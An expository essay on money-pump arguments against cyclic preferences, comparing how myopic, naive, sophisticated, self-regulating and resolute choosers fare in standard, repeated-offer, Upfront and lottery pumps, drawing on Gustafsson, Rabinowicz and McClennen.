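# Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice as responses to sequential money pumps

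## What is a money pump, and why does it work on an agent that takes each offer on its own?

A money pump is a series of trades, each attractive when offered, that leaves a person paying for something they could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to test preferences. If a person's preferences would lead them through such a series without any mistake of fact, the preferences themselves look irrational. How strong that inference is depends on how the person chooses. Dynamic choice theory, which studies sequences of decisions, describes several ways of choosing, and they aren't all vulnerable to the same money pumps.

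The best-known example goes back to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955). In the version in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean has three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate already has A. She prefers C to A because it pays a lot more, so she gives the dean $20 to swap them. But she prefers B to C, since B carries more prestige for only slightly less money, so she pays another $20 for B. For the same reason she prefers A to B, and she pays a third $20 to get A back. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean offers her C again.

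In the 1955 original, Mr. S. starts with the assistant post and pays a department head $25 each time, and the story breaks off as the third offer is coming. Davidson and colleagues credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Their main complaint was that Mr. S. has no rational choice among the three jobs, because whichever one he takes, he prefers another, rather than that he loses money. Gustafsson doubts that they even meant the bribes to show someone paying for what he could have kept. The term "money pump" came later, in a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

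### Preferences that run in a circle

The candidate prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences are cyclic. The contracts can't be ranked from best to worst, because any ranking that fit the preferences would have to put each contract above itself.

Each of the three comparisons looks reasonable on its own. A $500 difference is too small to outweigh a step in rank, and a $1,000 difference is big enough to outweigh two steps. Cycles arise easily when someone compares options two at a time on several criteria. Suppose a tenant judges three flats on rent, size and location, and prefers whichever flat wins on at least two of the three. From best to worst, the flats rank A, B, C on rent; B, C, A on size; and C, A, B on location. Then A beats B on rent and location, B beats C on rent and size, and C beats A on size and location. Cycles can also arise when the majorities are large.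 Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, builds a cycle of a hundred options and a hundred criteria in which every option beats the one before it on ninety-nine criteria, and the first option beats the last by the same margin.

Cyclic preferences can also come from differences too small to notice. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers the cup with less sugar for the sake of health. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it's sweeter. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

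The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes another case, invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up pays him $10,000 and feels no different from the setting below, so he prefers every setting to the one before it. Yet he would much rather be at 0 than at 1,000, where the pain is excruciating. The entry also cites experimental work, starting with a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky, which suggests that people with preferences that loop like this may be quite common.

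So cyclic preferences aren't an exotic disorder, and a proof that they are irrational would be worth having.

### The standard pump

The dean collects a bribe at every step. Gustafsson simplifies the example to a single payment at the end, which is the easiest version to reason about. This version needs one more outcome, A-minus, which is the same as A except that the agent has less of something it cares about. Gustafsson calls this a souring of A. The agent usually loses money, but it could lose any good it values, since an agent that doesn't care about money isn't irrational to lose it.

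Write X ≻ Y for "the agent prefers X to Y". The preferences are then:

A ≻ A-minus ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and also C ≻ A-minus.

In the first part, the payment is a real loss (A ≻ A-minus), but small enough that the agent still prefers A-minus to B. The last part is plausible because an agent that prefers C to A should also prefer C to a worse version of A.

The pump needs a suitable A-minus, because without one the agent could escape by never paying for anything. Gustafsson argues that anyone who prefers A to B prefers it by some margin, so there is some payment, perhaps a tiny one, that they would make to get A in place of B. If the smallest coin in circulation is worth more than that margin, the exploiter can demand the coin only with a certain probability. The pump then takes money only some of the time, but the exploiter still risks nothing. The size of the loss doesn't matter to the argument,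 since any payment for something the agent could have had for free is enough.

The agent starts with A and receives up to three offers in a row, and refusing any of them ends the series. A decision tree shows all the choices and chance events in such a problem, in order, and each one is called a node. The tree for this problem has three nodes, all of them choices.

| Node | The agent holds | The offer | Outcomes within reach |
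|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | trade A for C | A, C, B, A-minus |
| 2 | C | trade C for B | C, B, A-minus |
| 3 | B | trade B for A-minus | B, A-minus |

A plan specifies a choice at every node the agent might reach. The plans here lead to four different outcomes, which form the starting menu. The agent can refuse at once and keep A, accept once and stop with C, accept twice and stop with B, or accept all three offers and finish with A-minus.

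An agent that follows myopic choice judges each offer as if it were the only choice the agent would ever make. At node 1 it prefers C to A, so it trades. At node 2 it prefers B to C and trades again. At node 3 it prefers A-minus to B and trades a third time. It has now paid for A, which it could have kept for nothing.

Each of those decisions follows the agent's preferences exactly. The agent firmly prefers A to A-minus, with no conflict among its criteria, but it still ends up with A-minus because no node lets it choose between the two. A is no longer available when A-minus is offered.

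An agent whose preferences form a proper ranking doesn't need that comparison. Each trade it accepts moves it up the ranking, so when the trades are between certain outcomes, a series of accepted trades can't leave it worse off than when it began. The cyclic agent also prefers what it gets in each trade to what it gives up, but its preferences lead it back to where it started. After the third trade, it prefers C to A-minus, so the exploiter can offer C again and start a second round. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Alex begins with one type of computer and $100, pays a dollar per swap, and after one round has the same type of computer and $97. Further offers could take the rest of his money.

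### Choosing from the whole menu

One obvious fix for myopia is to consider every outcome within reach before making any trade. An agent that does this through naive choice picks the best plan still open to it at each node, without asking whether it will later depart from that plan.

It is hard to say which outcome is "best" for an agent with cyclic preferences. Under the usual rule, the agent may choose an outcome only if no other outcome on the menu is preferred to it. No outcome on the starting menu passes, because the agent prefers C to A, A to A-minus, A to B, and B to C. Davidson and colleagues found the same problem in the case of Mr. S. and took it as decisive against him.

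Rabinowicz thinks it settles less than that. On his account, to prefer x to y is to judge that x, and not y, would be choiceworthy (acceptable to choose) if those two were the only options. An option that loses one pairwise contest may therefore still be acceptable on a menu of three. With the three flats above, where the options all stand in the same relation to one another, it is natural to say that any of them would do. Rabinowicz also reports the philosopher Howard Sobel's explanation of how pairwise preferences can run in a circle. Supposing that one of just two outcomes will come about may change what the agent expects from each of them, and the supposition is different for each pair. Rabinowicz adds that this explanation extends to larger menus, so supposing that one of all three will come about may change the agent's expectations again.

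Rabinowicz therefore sorts cycles into benign and vicious. A cycle is benign if some of its outcomes are choiceworthy when the agent faces all of them together. It is vicious if none are, which leaves the agent no rational choice from the full set. McClennen, the main defender of resolute choice, assumes that every menu contains something choiceworthy, which makes all cycles benign. A naive agent with a vicious cycle can't choose a plan, since none leads to an acceptable outcome. A myopic agent looks at only two outcomes at a time, so the pump works on it whether the cycle is benign or vicious, as Rabinowicz notes.

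Making a cycle benign requires a rule for which outcomes are choiceworthy. Gustafsson uses the uncovered-choice rule, from the political theorist Thomas Schwartz. Y covers X if the agent prefers Y to X and to everything on the menu that it prefers X to. The rule permits the agent to choose any outcome that nothing on the menu covers. Preferring Y to X therefore doesn't rule out X if the agent also prefers X to something on the menu that it doesn't prefer Y to. The rule gives the following results for the starting menu.

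| Outcome | The agent prefers it to | The agent prefers to it | Does anything cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A-minus, B | C | No: C loses to B, which A beats |
| A-minus | B | A, C | Yes: A beats both A-minus and B |
| B | C | A, A-minus | No: A and A-minus both lose to C, which B beats |
| C | A, A-minus | B | No: B loses to A, which C beats |

A, B and C are all permissible, but A-minus is not. This seems right, because nobody should set out to get A-minus when A is available. But the verdict depends on the rule. Gustafsson points out that a different rule, which Schwartz had proposed earlier, would permit A-minus even from the starting menu.

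At node 1, the naive agent considers all four outcomes and rejects A-minus. It must then choose one of the other three, but the rule doesn't determine which. Suppose it chooses B. It plans to accept the first two offers and refuse the third, so it trades A for C and then C for B.

At node 3, only B and A-minus are left. The agent had rejected A-minus only because A covered it, and A is no longer available. Gustafsson says that the rule now allows the agent to take A-minus. In fact, the rule requires it, because with only two outcomes left, the preferred one, A-minus, covers B. A naive agent that reaches node 3 therefore pays and ends up with the outcome it ruled out two steps earlier.

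The problem starts earlier, at node 2, where the outcomes still available are C, B and A-minus. These form a cycle of their own, and with A gone, none of them is covered. From that point on, the rule would let the agent aim for A-minus on purpose.

Still, the naive agent can avoid the pump, whereas the myopic agent ends with A-minus every time. The naive agent might settle on A at node 1, refuse the first offer and keep its money. It might also settle on C and, if it stays with that choice at node 2, stop there. Whether it gets pumped depends on how it breaks a three-way tie, which is poor protection. The defect is that its plan for B requires it to refuse A-minus at node 3, which it will not do when it gets there, and naive choice never has it check whether it will follow the plan.

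### What the agent has to know

The standard money pump is a less serious problem for cyclic preferences than it looks. Even Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments, concedes that it isn't very convincing.

The argument's weak spot is that the agent doesn't know which offers are coming. In the dean's office, the candidate learns of each offer only when the dean makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise has Alex meet a series of "unanticipated" trading opportunities. But a person who loses money because they lack information need not be irrational. A card player will lose to an opponent who has seen the deck, however well he plays. Schwartz argued in 1986 that being money-pumped by someone who knows more than you do is no sign of a fault in your preferences. In the same year, the philosopher Frederic Schick observed that a person who sees what is coming can stop the pump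 by turning an offer down.

Rabinowicz turns the objection into a condition on any argument of this type. The argument has to show that the agent does badly by its own standards, given the information it has, so the agent must know at least as much as the exploiter, including any plan the exploiter is following. Gustafsson builds the same condition into his definition of a money-pump argument, which has to show an otherwise rational agent paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole decision problem in advance. He also mentions a slightly different condition from the philosopher Rachael Briggs, which allows the exploiter to know more than the agent as long as the exploiter behaves as the agent expects.

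Suppose the agent sees the entire tree before the first offer. The myopic agent ignores it and still compares only C with A. The naive agent uses the tree to list the available plans, but can still end up with A-minus. So the standard pump can satisfy the knowledge condition and still exploit both agents. But the loss now has two possible explanations: the preferences may be at fault, or the agent may be at fault for ignoring what it knows. A defender of cyclic preferences will choose the second explanation, which seems entirely fair in the case of a myopic agent. To show that the preferences are at fault, one needs a pump that exploits an agent who makes good use of its knowledge.

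The agent's preferences must also stay the same from the first node to the last. Several critics, including Robert Nozick, have objected that a sensible person about to lose money would revise their preferences. Gustafsson agrees that doing so is not irrational, but he denies that it helps. If the agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to avoid the loss, the argument against those preferences has succeeded.

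Dynamic choice theory has two main policies for an agent that knows the decision tree and wants to use that knowledge. A sophisticated agent works backward from the last choices in the tree, predicting what it will choose later and using those predictions to decide what to choose now. A resolute agent adopts a plan and follows it, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan.

### Where the names come from

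These labels grew out of a different problem. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a consumer who makes the best possible spending plan today will later follow it if nothing unexpected happens. He concluded that they generally won't, unless they discount the future at a constant rate. A familiar example is someone who always resolves to start saving next month, but puts it off again when the month arrives because they give more weight to the present.

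Strotz called a consumer who fails to notice this a "spendthrift". A consumer who does notice can bind their future self in advance, which Strotz called "precommitment". His article opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up. A consumer who can't do this can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Strotz called this "consistent planning", and sophisticated choice developed from it. His consumer's preferences shift as dates draw near, whereas the candidate in the dean's office wants the same things from start to finish. In both problems, though, the agent's later choices differ from the plan it liked best at the outset.

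The economists Robert Pollak (1968) and Peter Hammond (1976) took up Strotz's distinction, and Gustafsson cites both for the terms "naive" and "sophisticated". The term "resolute" comes from Edward McClennen, whose *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) also describes Strotz's article as separating myopic from sophisticated choice.

The literature on "myopic" choice is confusing because the word has had at least three meanings. In Strotz's title, myopia means giving near pleasures more weight than distant ones. Lotito's review of the field, *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, treats "myopic" and "naive" as synonyms. She uses Hammond's example of a potential addict, who can leave a drug alone, take it for a while and stop, or take it and become addicted. Lotito's myopic agent at first likes the second plan best and sets out to follow it, but once it has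 started, addiction reverses that preference and it doesn't stop. Gustafsson would call this agent naive, because it surveyed all three plans and chose its favourite. He reserves "myopic" for an agent that looks at no plans at all, a usage he takes from McClennen and from a 1984 paper by Dow.

The choice of word makes little difference for the addict, but it matters in the standard pump. There, an agent that doesn't consider plans is certain to end up with A-minus, while one that chooses a favourite plan has a chance of keeping A.

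## Does looking ahead stop the pump?

Looking ahead stops the standard pump. A sophisticated agent reasons by backward induction, starting at node 3, where it would hold B and could trade it for A-minus. It prefers A-minus, so it predicts that it would trade. At node 2 it would hold C, and the exploiter would offer B. Because it would then trade B for A-minus, accepting B means ending up with A-minus. It prefers C to A-minus, so it would refuse. At node 1, accepting therefore means ending up with C, and refusing means keeping A. The agent prefers C, so it makes that one trade and pays nothing.

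The sophisticated agent stops at C, even though it prefers B to C and could get B by accepting two trades and refusing the third. Unlike the naive agent, it knows that once it had B, it would accept the third trade too.

The agent would escape the pump even if it didn't prefer C to A-minus. If it preferred A-minus to C, it would expect to accept the trades at nodes 2 and 3, so accepting the first trade would leave it with A-minus. Because it prefers A to A-minus, it would refuse the first trade.

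Rabinowicz shows that this holds for every pump in which a refusal ends the series, regardless of how many options the cycle contains or how many rounds the exploiter has planned. The agent correctly predicts the final outcome of accepting the first trade, and accepts only if it prefers that outcome to what it already has. So it either keeps what it started with or ends up with something it likes better.

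An agent that looks ahead won't complete a single cycle. If each trade costs a little and the agent goes round at least once before finishing with B, it must have held B earlier, when it had paid less. It would have refused the next trade then, because it could foresee that trading on would leave it with the same B and less money.

In the 1990s, McClennen and Rabinowicz both used reasoning like this to conclude that money pumps work only on short-sighted agents. But in the autumn of 1997, Rabinowicz found one that works on an agent with foresight.

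### An exploiter who keeps asking

He changes the standard pump slightly so that if the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it at the next stage. If the agent accepts, the exploiter moves on to the next trade in the cycle. There are three stages, so the agent always makes three choices, and it knows all this in advance. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, reduced the design to a single payment, which gives a tree with seven nodes. The table lists the nodes in the order backward induction solves them.

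| Node | Choices so far | The agent holds | The offer | What it does, and why | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | accepted twice | B | A-minus | accepts: A-minus over B | A-minus |
| 5 | accepted, then refused | C | B | accepts: B over C | B |
| 6 | refused, then accepted | C | B | accepts: B over C | B |
| 7 | refused twice | A | C | accepts: C over A | C |
| 2 | accepted | C | B | accepts: A-minus (via node 4) over B (via node 5) | A-minus |
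| 3 | refused | A | C | accepts: B (via node 6) over C (via node 7) | B |
| 1 | none | A | C | accepts: A-minus (via node 2) over B (via node 3) | A-minus |

The agent knows from the start that it will accept all three offers and end up paying for A, which it could keep by refusing all three.

In the standard pump, the agent escaped by refusing at node 2, because it would then keep C for good and it preferred C to A-minus. Here, refusing at node 2 only leads to node 5, where the exploiter offers B again and the agent takes it. Refusing therefore results in B, and since the agent prefers A-minus to B, its preference for C over A-minus no longer gives it a reason to refuse.

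Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for a cycle of any length and any number of stages. At the last stage the agent accepts, since it prefers what the exploiter is offering and no more offers will follow. Now take any earlier stage, and suppose the agent would accept every later offer. If *m* stages remain after this one, refusing now leads to *m* more trades and accepting leads to *m* + 1. The extra trade carries the agent one step further round the cycle, to an option it prefers, so it accepts now as well. The same reasoning applies at each stage back to the first, so the agent accepts every offer. The proof assumes only that the small fee never outweighs the preference for the next option, however many fees the agent has already paid. In Rabinowicz's original version, with a fee on every trade, two rounds of a three-option cycle cost the agent six fees.

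Calling the cycle benign doesn't help either. The full menu may contain an acceptable choice, but an agent using backward induction compares only two outcomes at a time.

### Trusting yourself after a mistake

The weak point of this pump is its reliance on backward induction. To decide at node 1, the agent has to predict what it would do at node 3. But it reaches node 3 only by refusing the first offer, which is irrational according to backward induction. An agent that has just made an irrational choice has some evidence that it makes irrational choices, so it is unclear why the agent should assume at node 1 that it would choose well from node 3 on.

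The worry comes from game theory, and Gustafsson traces it to Binmore's *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that the problem may go beyond lost trust. The agent might actually choose badly after an irrational move, because irrational choices can become a habit.

Gustafsson gives an example in which the worry blocks the repeated-offer pump. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepted the first offer, it would refuse the next two and be left with C. It also expects that if it refused the first offer, it would choose sensibly afterwards and end up with B. It prefers B to C, so it should refuse the first offer. It then accepts C when the exploiter offers it again, trades C for B, and pays nothing.

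The agent does expect that it would irrationally keep C at node 5 when it could have B. But it would reach node 5 only by accepting the first offer, which is irrational given its expectations. So it never expects to act irrationally after a rational choice. Ruling out these expectations would mean claiming that rationality requires an agent to keep expecting to choose rationally even after it has chosen irrationally, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

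Rabinowicz was aware of the difficulty when he published the pump. He answered that in a short series, an agent with a firm habit of backward induction could treat a past lapse as an isolated mistake and keep trusting itself. That seems right, but it shows only that such trust can be reasonable, and an argument that cyclic preferences are irrational works only if the trust is required.

### Paying first

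*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes a tree that avoids the problem. The agent starts with A and is offered up to three trades in a row: A for B, B for C, and C for A-plus, which is A with a small bonus. A refusal ends the series. The agent prefers C to A-plus, so it would refuse the last trade. It prefers B to C, so it would refuse the second. It prefers A to B, so it refuses the first, and misses the bonus it could have had by making all three trades. This is self-defeating, but no one has made money from the agent. Rabinowicz believed at the time that exploitation would need a tree like the repeated-offer pump.

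In 2020, he and Gustafsson published the Upfront Money Pump, which showed that he was wrong. The agent again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the series.

| Node | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | it ends with A-minus | it goes on to node 2 |
| 2 | it ends with B | it goes on to node 3 |
| 3 | it ends with C | it keeps A |

Accepting the first offer just gives money away, yet an agent that uses backward induction accepts it. At node 3 it would take C, which it prefers to A. At node 2 the choice is therefore between B and C, and it would take B. At node 1 the choice is therefore between A-minus and B, and it takes A-minus.

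This is the same kind of reasoning as before, and Binmore's worry seems to apply even more strongly, since nodes 2 and 3 come after a refusal that is irrational according to backward induction. But in this tree, a much weaker assumption is enough to reach the same verdict. It says that as long as the agent has made no irrational choice, it stays rational and trusts itself to be rational at any later node it can reach without an irrational choice. The proof is by contradiction.

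1. Suppose that refusing at node 1 is rational. The agent then arrives at node 2 with its rationality and its self-trust intact.
2. Suppose that refusing at node 2 is rational too. The agent would then also arrive at node 3 in good order, where it would take C, and at node 2 it can predict this. But it prefers B to C, so refusing at node 2 is irrational after all. This contradicts the supposition, so at node 2 the agent takes B.
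3. At node 1 the agent can predict that too. But it prefers A-minus to B, so refusing at node 1 is irrational, which contradicts the first supposition.

Refusing at node 1 is therefore irrational, and the agent must pay.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that nothing rules out accepting as the rational choice, so we need not conclude that the agent goes wrong whatever it does. If the agent expects that it would take B after refusing, as it well might, then A-minus is the better of the two outcomes it can expect.

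The proof works because every move that backward induction prescribes in this tree ends the series. Rabinowicz calls such problems BI-terminating. The agent knows exactly what accepting would bring, so it needs a prediction only for refusing. There the proof can suppose that refusing is rational, which preserves the agent's trust in its own future rationality. In the repeated-offer pump, accepting the first offer leads to further choices. A similar proof would have to show that accepting leads to A-minus, and it can't do so while accepting might itself be irrational.

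The trick that defeated the repeated-offer pump fails against the Upfront pump, because the expectation it relies on undermines itself. Suppose the agent expects that, after refusing the first offer, it would irrationally refuse the other two as well and so keep A. It prefers A to A-minus, so refusing the first offer would be rational. But then it would reach node 2 without having done anything irrational, and there it would take B, contrary to what it expected.

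The weaker assumption has since been used against preferences that need not be cyclic. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, present money pumps for agents who care whether the odds of a bet are known. They too avoid assuming that rational agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also consider an earlier design that doesn't need backward induction. The agent owns one unit each of A, B and C. The exploiter offers to swap the agent's A for a C, a C for a B, and, for a small fee, a B for an A. It makes each offer regardless of how the agent responds to the others. The agent prefers what it holds after each swap to what it held before, whichever other swaps it makes, but after all three it has its original goods back, minus the fee. The agent doesn't have to predict its own choices.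 However, the design works only for goods that come in units, so it can't exploit a candidate choosing between three jobs. It also works only if the agent's liking for another unit doesn't depend on how many it already has. Finally, the argument requires that the agent's earlier choices have no effect on its later ones, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz think is hard to guarantee.

### A million-dollar version

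The Upfront pump extends easily to longer cycles. The exploiter first offers the agent a soured version of what it has, and then each of the other options in turn. The exploiter can also raise the price. In the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, the exploiter makes the following offers in order until the agent accepts one.

| Offer | What the agent gets | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| first | A | $1,000,000.02 |
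| second | B | $1,000,000.01 |
| third | C | $1,000,000.00 |
| fourth | A | $999,999.99 |
| … | … | … |
| third from last | A | $0.03 |
| second from last | B | $0.02 |
| last | C | $0.01 |
| (after refusing them all) | A | nothing |

Each offer costs one cent more than the one after it, and gives the agent something it prefers by more than a cent. At the last offer, the agent would pay one cent for C rather than keep A. Knowing that, it would pay two cents for B at the offer before, and knowing that, three cents for A at the offer before that. If there are a little over a hundred million offers, the same reasoning leads the agent to pay more than a million dollars at the first offer for the contract it already had, and the later offers are never made.

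The proof by contradiction requires the assumption that a one-cent difference never reverses a preference between neighbouring options, however much both cost. This seems a modest assumption for someone with a million dollars to lose. The decision tree is very long, but the proof still works by induction on the number of offers.

### Was A ever really available?

One objection to the Upfront pump is that the agent never had the option of keeping A for free. Keeping A requires refusing B and then refusing C, and at node 1 the agent can't make its later self do that. Taking A-minus is then the best it can do, and doing the best one can isn't irrational.

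Gustafsson accepts that the first choice is rational given the agent's preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves. No one prevents the agent from refusing at node 2 or node 3, and its cyclic preferences are the only reason it can't count on itself to do so.

Another way to avoid the pump is to describe the outcomes more finely. The agent might prefer A-minus to B in general, but prefer B to "A-minus when I could have kept A". With that preference it would refuse the first offer. Gustafsson replies that if people could split outcomes as finely as they liked, no pattern of choices would ever show anyone to be irrational, since a new label could explain away any violation. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, which he thinks it does here.

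Cycles that no exploiter could set up are also a problem for that principle. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home when mountaineering is the alternative, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences contain no cycle if the two ways of staying at home count as different outcomes. Suppose he also prefers mountaineering to "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome". That completes a cycle, but nobody can offer him this last choice, since offering it would give him an alternative other than Rome. Gustafsson answers that the man may reasonably care about whether he is a coward. Someone could offer him "staying at home without being a coward" against mountaineering, so the pump is possible again. This answer works for every such case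 only if a suitable redescription can be found each time.

### Refusing to start down the path

A more promising defence changes how the agent uses its predictions. Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016) defends a policy of self-regulation. As Gustafsson states it, when the agent can, it avoids any option that might lead by rationally permitted steps to an outcome it would have rejected in a direct choice among all the outcomes.

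In the Upfront pump, the full menu is A, A-minus, B and C. Under the uncovered-choice rule, the agent would reject only A-minus. Accepting the first offer leads directly to A-minus, so the self-regulating agent refuses the offer. It may end up with A, B or C, but it won't pay for A.

Gustafsson's main reply is that the proof by contradiction also applies to a self-regulating agent. If the agent refuses at node 1, it is still rational at node 2 and will take B, which it likes less than A-minus. Self-regulation therefore requires a choice that the proof has shown to be irrational. Ahmed anticipated this and answered that self-regulators with cyclic preferences escape exploitation anyway. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, since the question is whether the preferences are rational. Ahmed also answered that an agent that has predicted its later choices should pick whichever available result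 it would have chosen from the full menu. Gustafsson objects that this restates self-regulation and so assumes what Ahmed needs to show.

It isn't clear that Gustafsson wins this exchange. If Ahmed begs the question, Gustafsson's proof seems to do so too. It assumes that an agent who can expect either A-minus or B must follow its preference between those two, which a self-regulator denies. On Rabinowicz's account, a preference for A-minus over B means that A-minus would be the acceptable one if they were the only options, but at node 1 the tree still contains A and C.

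Gustafsson also has a pump designed for self-regulators. He starts from a design by the philosopher John Cantwell, in which the agent first picks one of three branches. The first branch ends in a choice between A-minus and B, the second between B-minus and C, and the third between C-minus and A. The agent takes the soured option on every branch, so it always pays for something it could have had for free. Self-regulation can't help, since every branch leads to a soured outcome. But an agent that began with A might finish with C-minus, which it prefers to A. The exploiter may have to give up C to collect the fee, which is hard to call exploitation.

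To fix this, Gustafsson uses lotteries. The agent starts with a ticket that gives it a one-in-three chance each of A, B and C. The exploiter offers to swap it for a soured ticket, which gives A-minus, B-minus or C-minus at the same odds. If the agent refuses, the draw takes place and the exploiter makes one more offer, which depends on the result.

| The agent draws | The exploiter then offers |
|---|---|
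| A | C, soured twice |
| B | A, soured twice |
| C | B, soured twice |

As long as the fees are small, the agent accepts in every case, because it prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C. Refusing the first swap therefore leaves it with equal chances of A, B and C, each soured twice, while accepting leaves it with the same chances but each outcome soured only once. It would have rejected both from the full menu, because the original ticket beats them, so self-regulation rules out neither. The agent accepts the first swap because the loss is smaller, and so pays for a ticket it already had. This tree is also BI-terminating, so Binmore's worry doesn't apply.

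A defender of cycles could still reject Gustafsson's assumption that a ticket is worse if it gives the same prizes at the same odds with money taken off each. That assumption conflicts with the principle that a ticket is better if the agent prefers its prize in every draw. Where the original ticket gives A, the agent would rather have the soured C from the twice-soured ticket, and the same goes for the other two draws, so the second principle makes the twice-soured ticket better. Gustafsson notes the conflict and points out that the two principles together already rule out preferences like these, so someone who keeps the cycle has to give up one of them. Giving up the first means preferring a lottery that differs from another only in paying out less, which is hard to accept.

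### Does being exploitable make the preferences irrational?

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave this question open in their joint paper. They have answered it differently in their own work.

Gustafsson's argument needs two principles. The first is that it's irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. The second is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force a person to break a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. Whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet, so it doesn't matter that hardly anyone will ever face an Upfront pump. For the same reason, showing that cyclic preferences do more good than harm in practice wouldn't defend them.

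Rabinowicz, in the paper that introduced the repeated-offer pump, accepts that cyclic preferences are exploitable but denies that this is decisive against them, since preferences have reasons behind them as well as consequences. If a person has good reasons for each comparison, because the options differ on several criteria that all matter, a possible loss may not be enough to overturn those reasons.

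He supports this with a case about beliefs. Suppose a woman fears that brainwashing may leave her too sceptical about some claim. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that by tomorrow she will consider the claim only 50% likely. She now thinks the claim would still be 75% likely even if that happened. A bookmaker can take money from her as follows.

- Today he sells her a bet for $1 that pays $5 if the scepticism sets in.
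- Today he also sells her a bet for $15 that pays $20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if the scepticism doesn't set in.
- Tomorrow, if the scepticism has set in, he buys the second bet back for $10.

Each deal is fair by her own probabilities at the time. If the scepticism doesn't set in, she loses $1. If it does, she makes $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the second, so she is down $1 either way. Foreseeing this loss doesn't help her if the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer whatever she buys today, and adds a tiny bonus to each bet. She will take tomorrow's offer in any case, so turning down today's bets gains her nothing. Yet her beliefs are sensible for someone who expects to be brainwashed.

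As Rabinowicz admits, the parallel isn't exact. The woman expects her judgment to get worse, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences expects to want the same things tomorrow as it does today. He therefore adds a case about a married couple who own things jointly but trade separately. The wife prefers C to A, and A to B. The husband prefers B to C. An exploiter can get the wife to swap A for C, the husband to swap C for B, and the wife to swap B for A, charging a fee each time. The couple lose money although neither has cyclic preferences and each trade is rational. Rabinowicz thinks that a person at different times is in much the same position. In his view, it's good if the person's decisions at different times fit together, but this isn't required for rationality.

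Gustafsson replies to a similar defence by the philosopher Brian Hedden, who compares the agent's successive selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, two rational players reach a result that is worse for both than another available to them. Gustafsson points out that the players want different things, and that there would be no dilemma if they didn't. The agent in a money pump has the same preferences at every node and knows what it has already chosen, so its successive selves should have no trouble cooperating. The couple also lose money because they disagree. Since the cyclic agent has no one to disagree with, the cycle in its preferences is the obvious thing to blame for its loss.

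That answers the analogy but not the point about grounds. The tenant with three flats still has a reason for each comparison, and the pump doesn't show which of those reasons is bad.

Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, also does not blame the agent. His character George uses backward induction and has cyclic preferences that Sobel considers reasonable. Backward induction protects George from the standard pump but leads him to lose money in Rabinowicz's. He would be safe if he could commit to a course of action and keep to it, and Sobel thinks that lacking this ability is a misfortune rather than a fault.

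Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that all money pumps work only on agents that settle each issue separately. These include sophisticated agents, which predict their later moves but decide only on the current move at each node. Given his own doubts about the pumps, he draws the more modest conclusion that an agent should not have cyclic preferences if it means to decide things one at a time. Rabinowicz thinks this advice matters most when the offers are spread over time, because it is easy to consider several offers together when they arrive together, but much harder to settle today what one will do next month. Isaac Levi, another philosopher in this debate, held the opposite view, that exploitation arguments have force only when all the offers come at once.

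An agent that made all its choices together would pick one path through the whole decision tree at the start. Rabinowicz regards McClennen's resolute choice as a milder and perhaps more realistic form of this, since a resolute agent could leave the path at any node but stays on it.

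## How does keeping to a plan stop the pump?

A resolute agent decides what it wants from the whole tree before it makes its first choice. The policy comes from McClennen (1990), and Rabinowicz describes it as a four-step procedure.

1. The agent lists all the outcomes it could reach by following some plan. These form the starting menu.
2. It judges which of them would be choiceworthy if they were all on offer at once.
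3. It picks one of those and adopts a plan that leads to it.
4. At every node it reaches, it does what the plan prescribes.

The resolute agent takes the first three steps only once, whereas a naive agent repeats them at every node, with fewer outcomes to choose from each time. A sophisticated agent never considers the full set of outcomes.

In the standard pump, the uncovered-choice rule lets the agent choose A, B or C from the starting menu, but not A-minus. Suppose it chooses B, the choice that led to the naive agent's loss. It trades A for C and C for B, then refuses A-minus at node 3, although it prefers A-minus to B. It ends up with B and has paid nothing.

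The repeated-offer pump requires more refusals, because the exploiter repeats every offer the agent turns down. The agent must refuse once to end up with B, twice to end up with C, and three times to keep A. Repeating offers let the exploiter pump an agent with foresight, but it doesn't work on an agent that keeps refusing.

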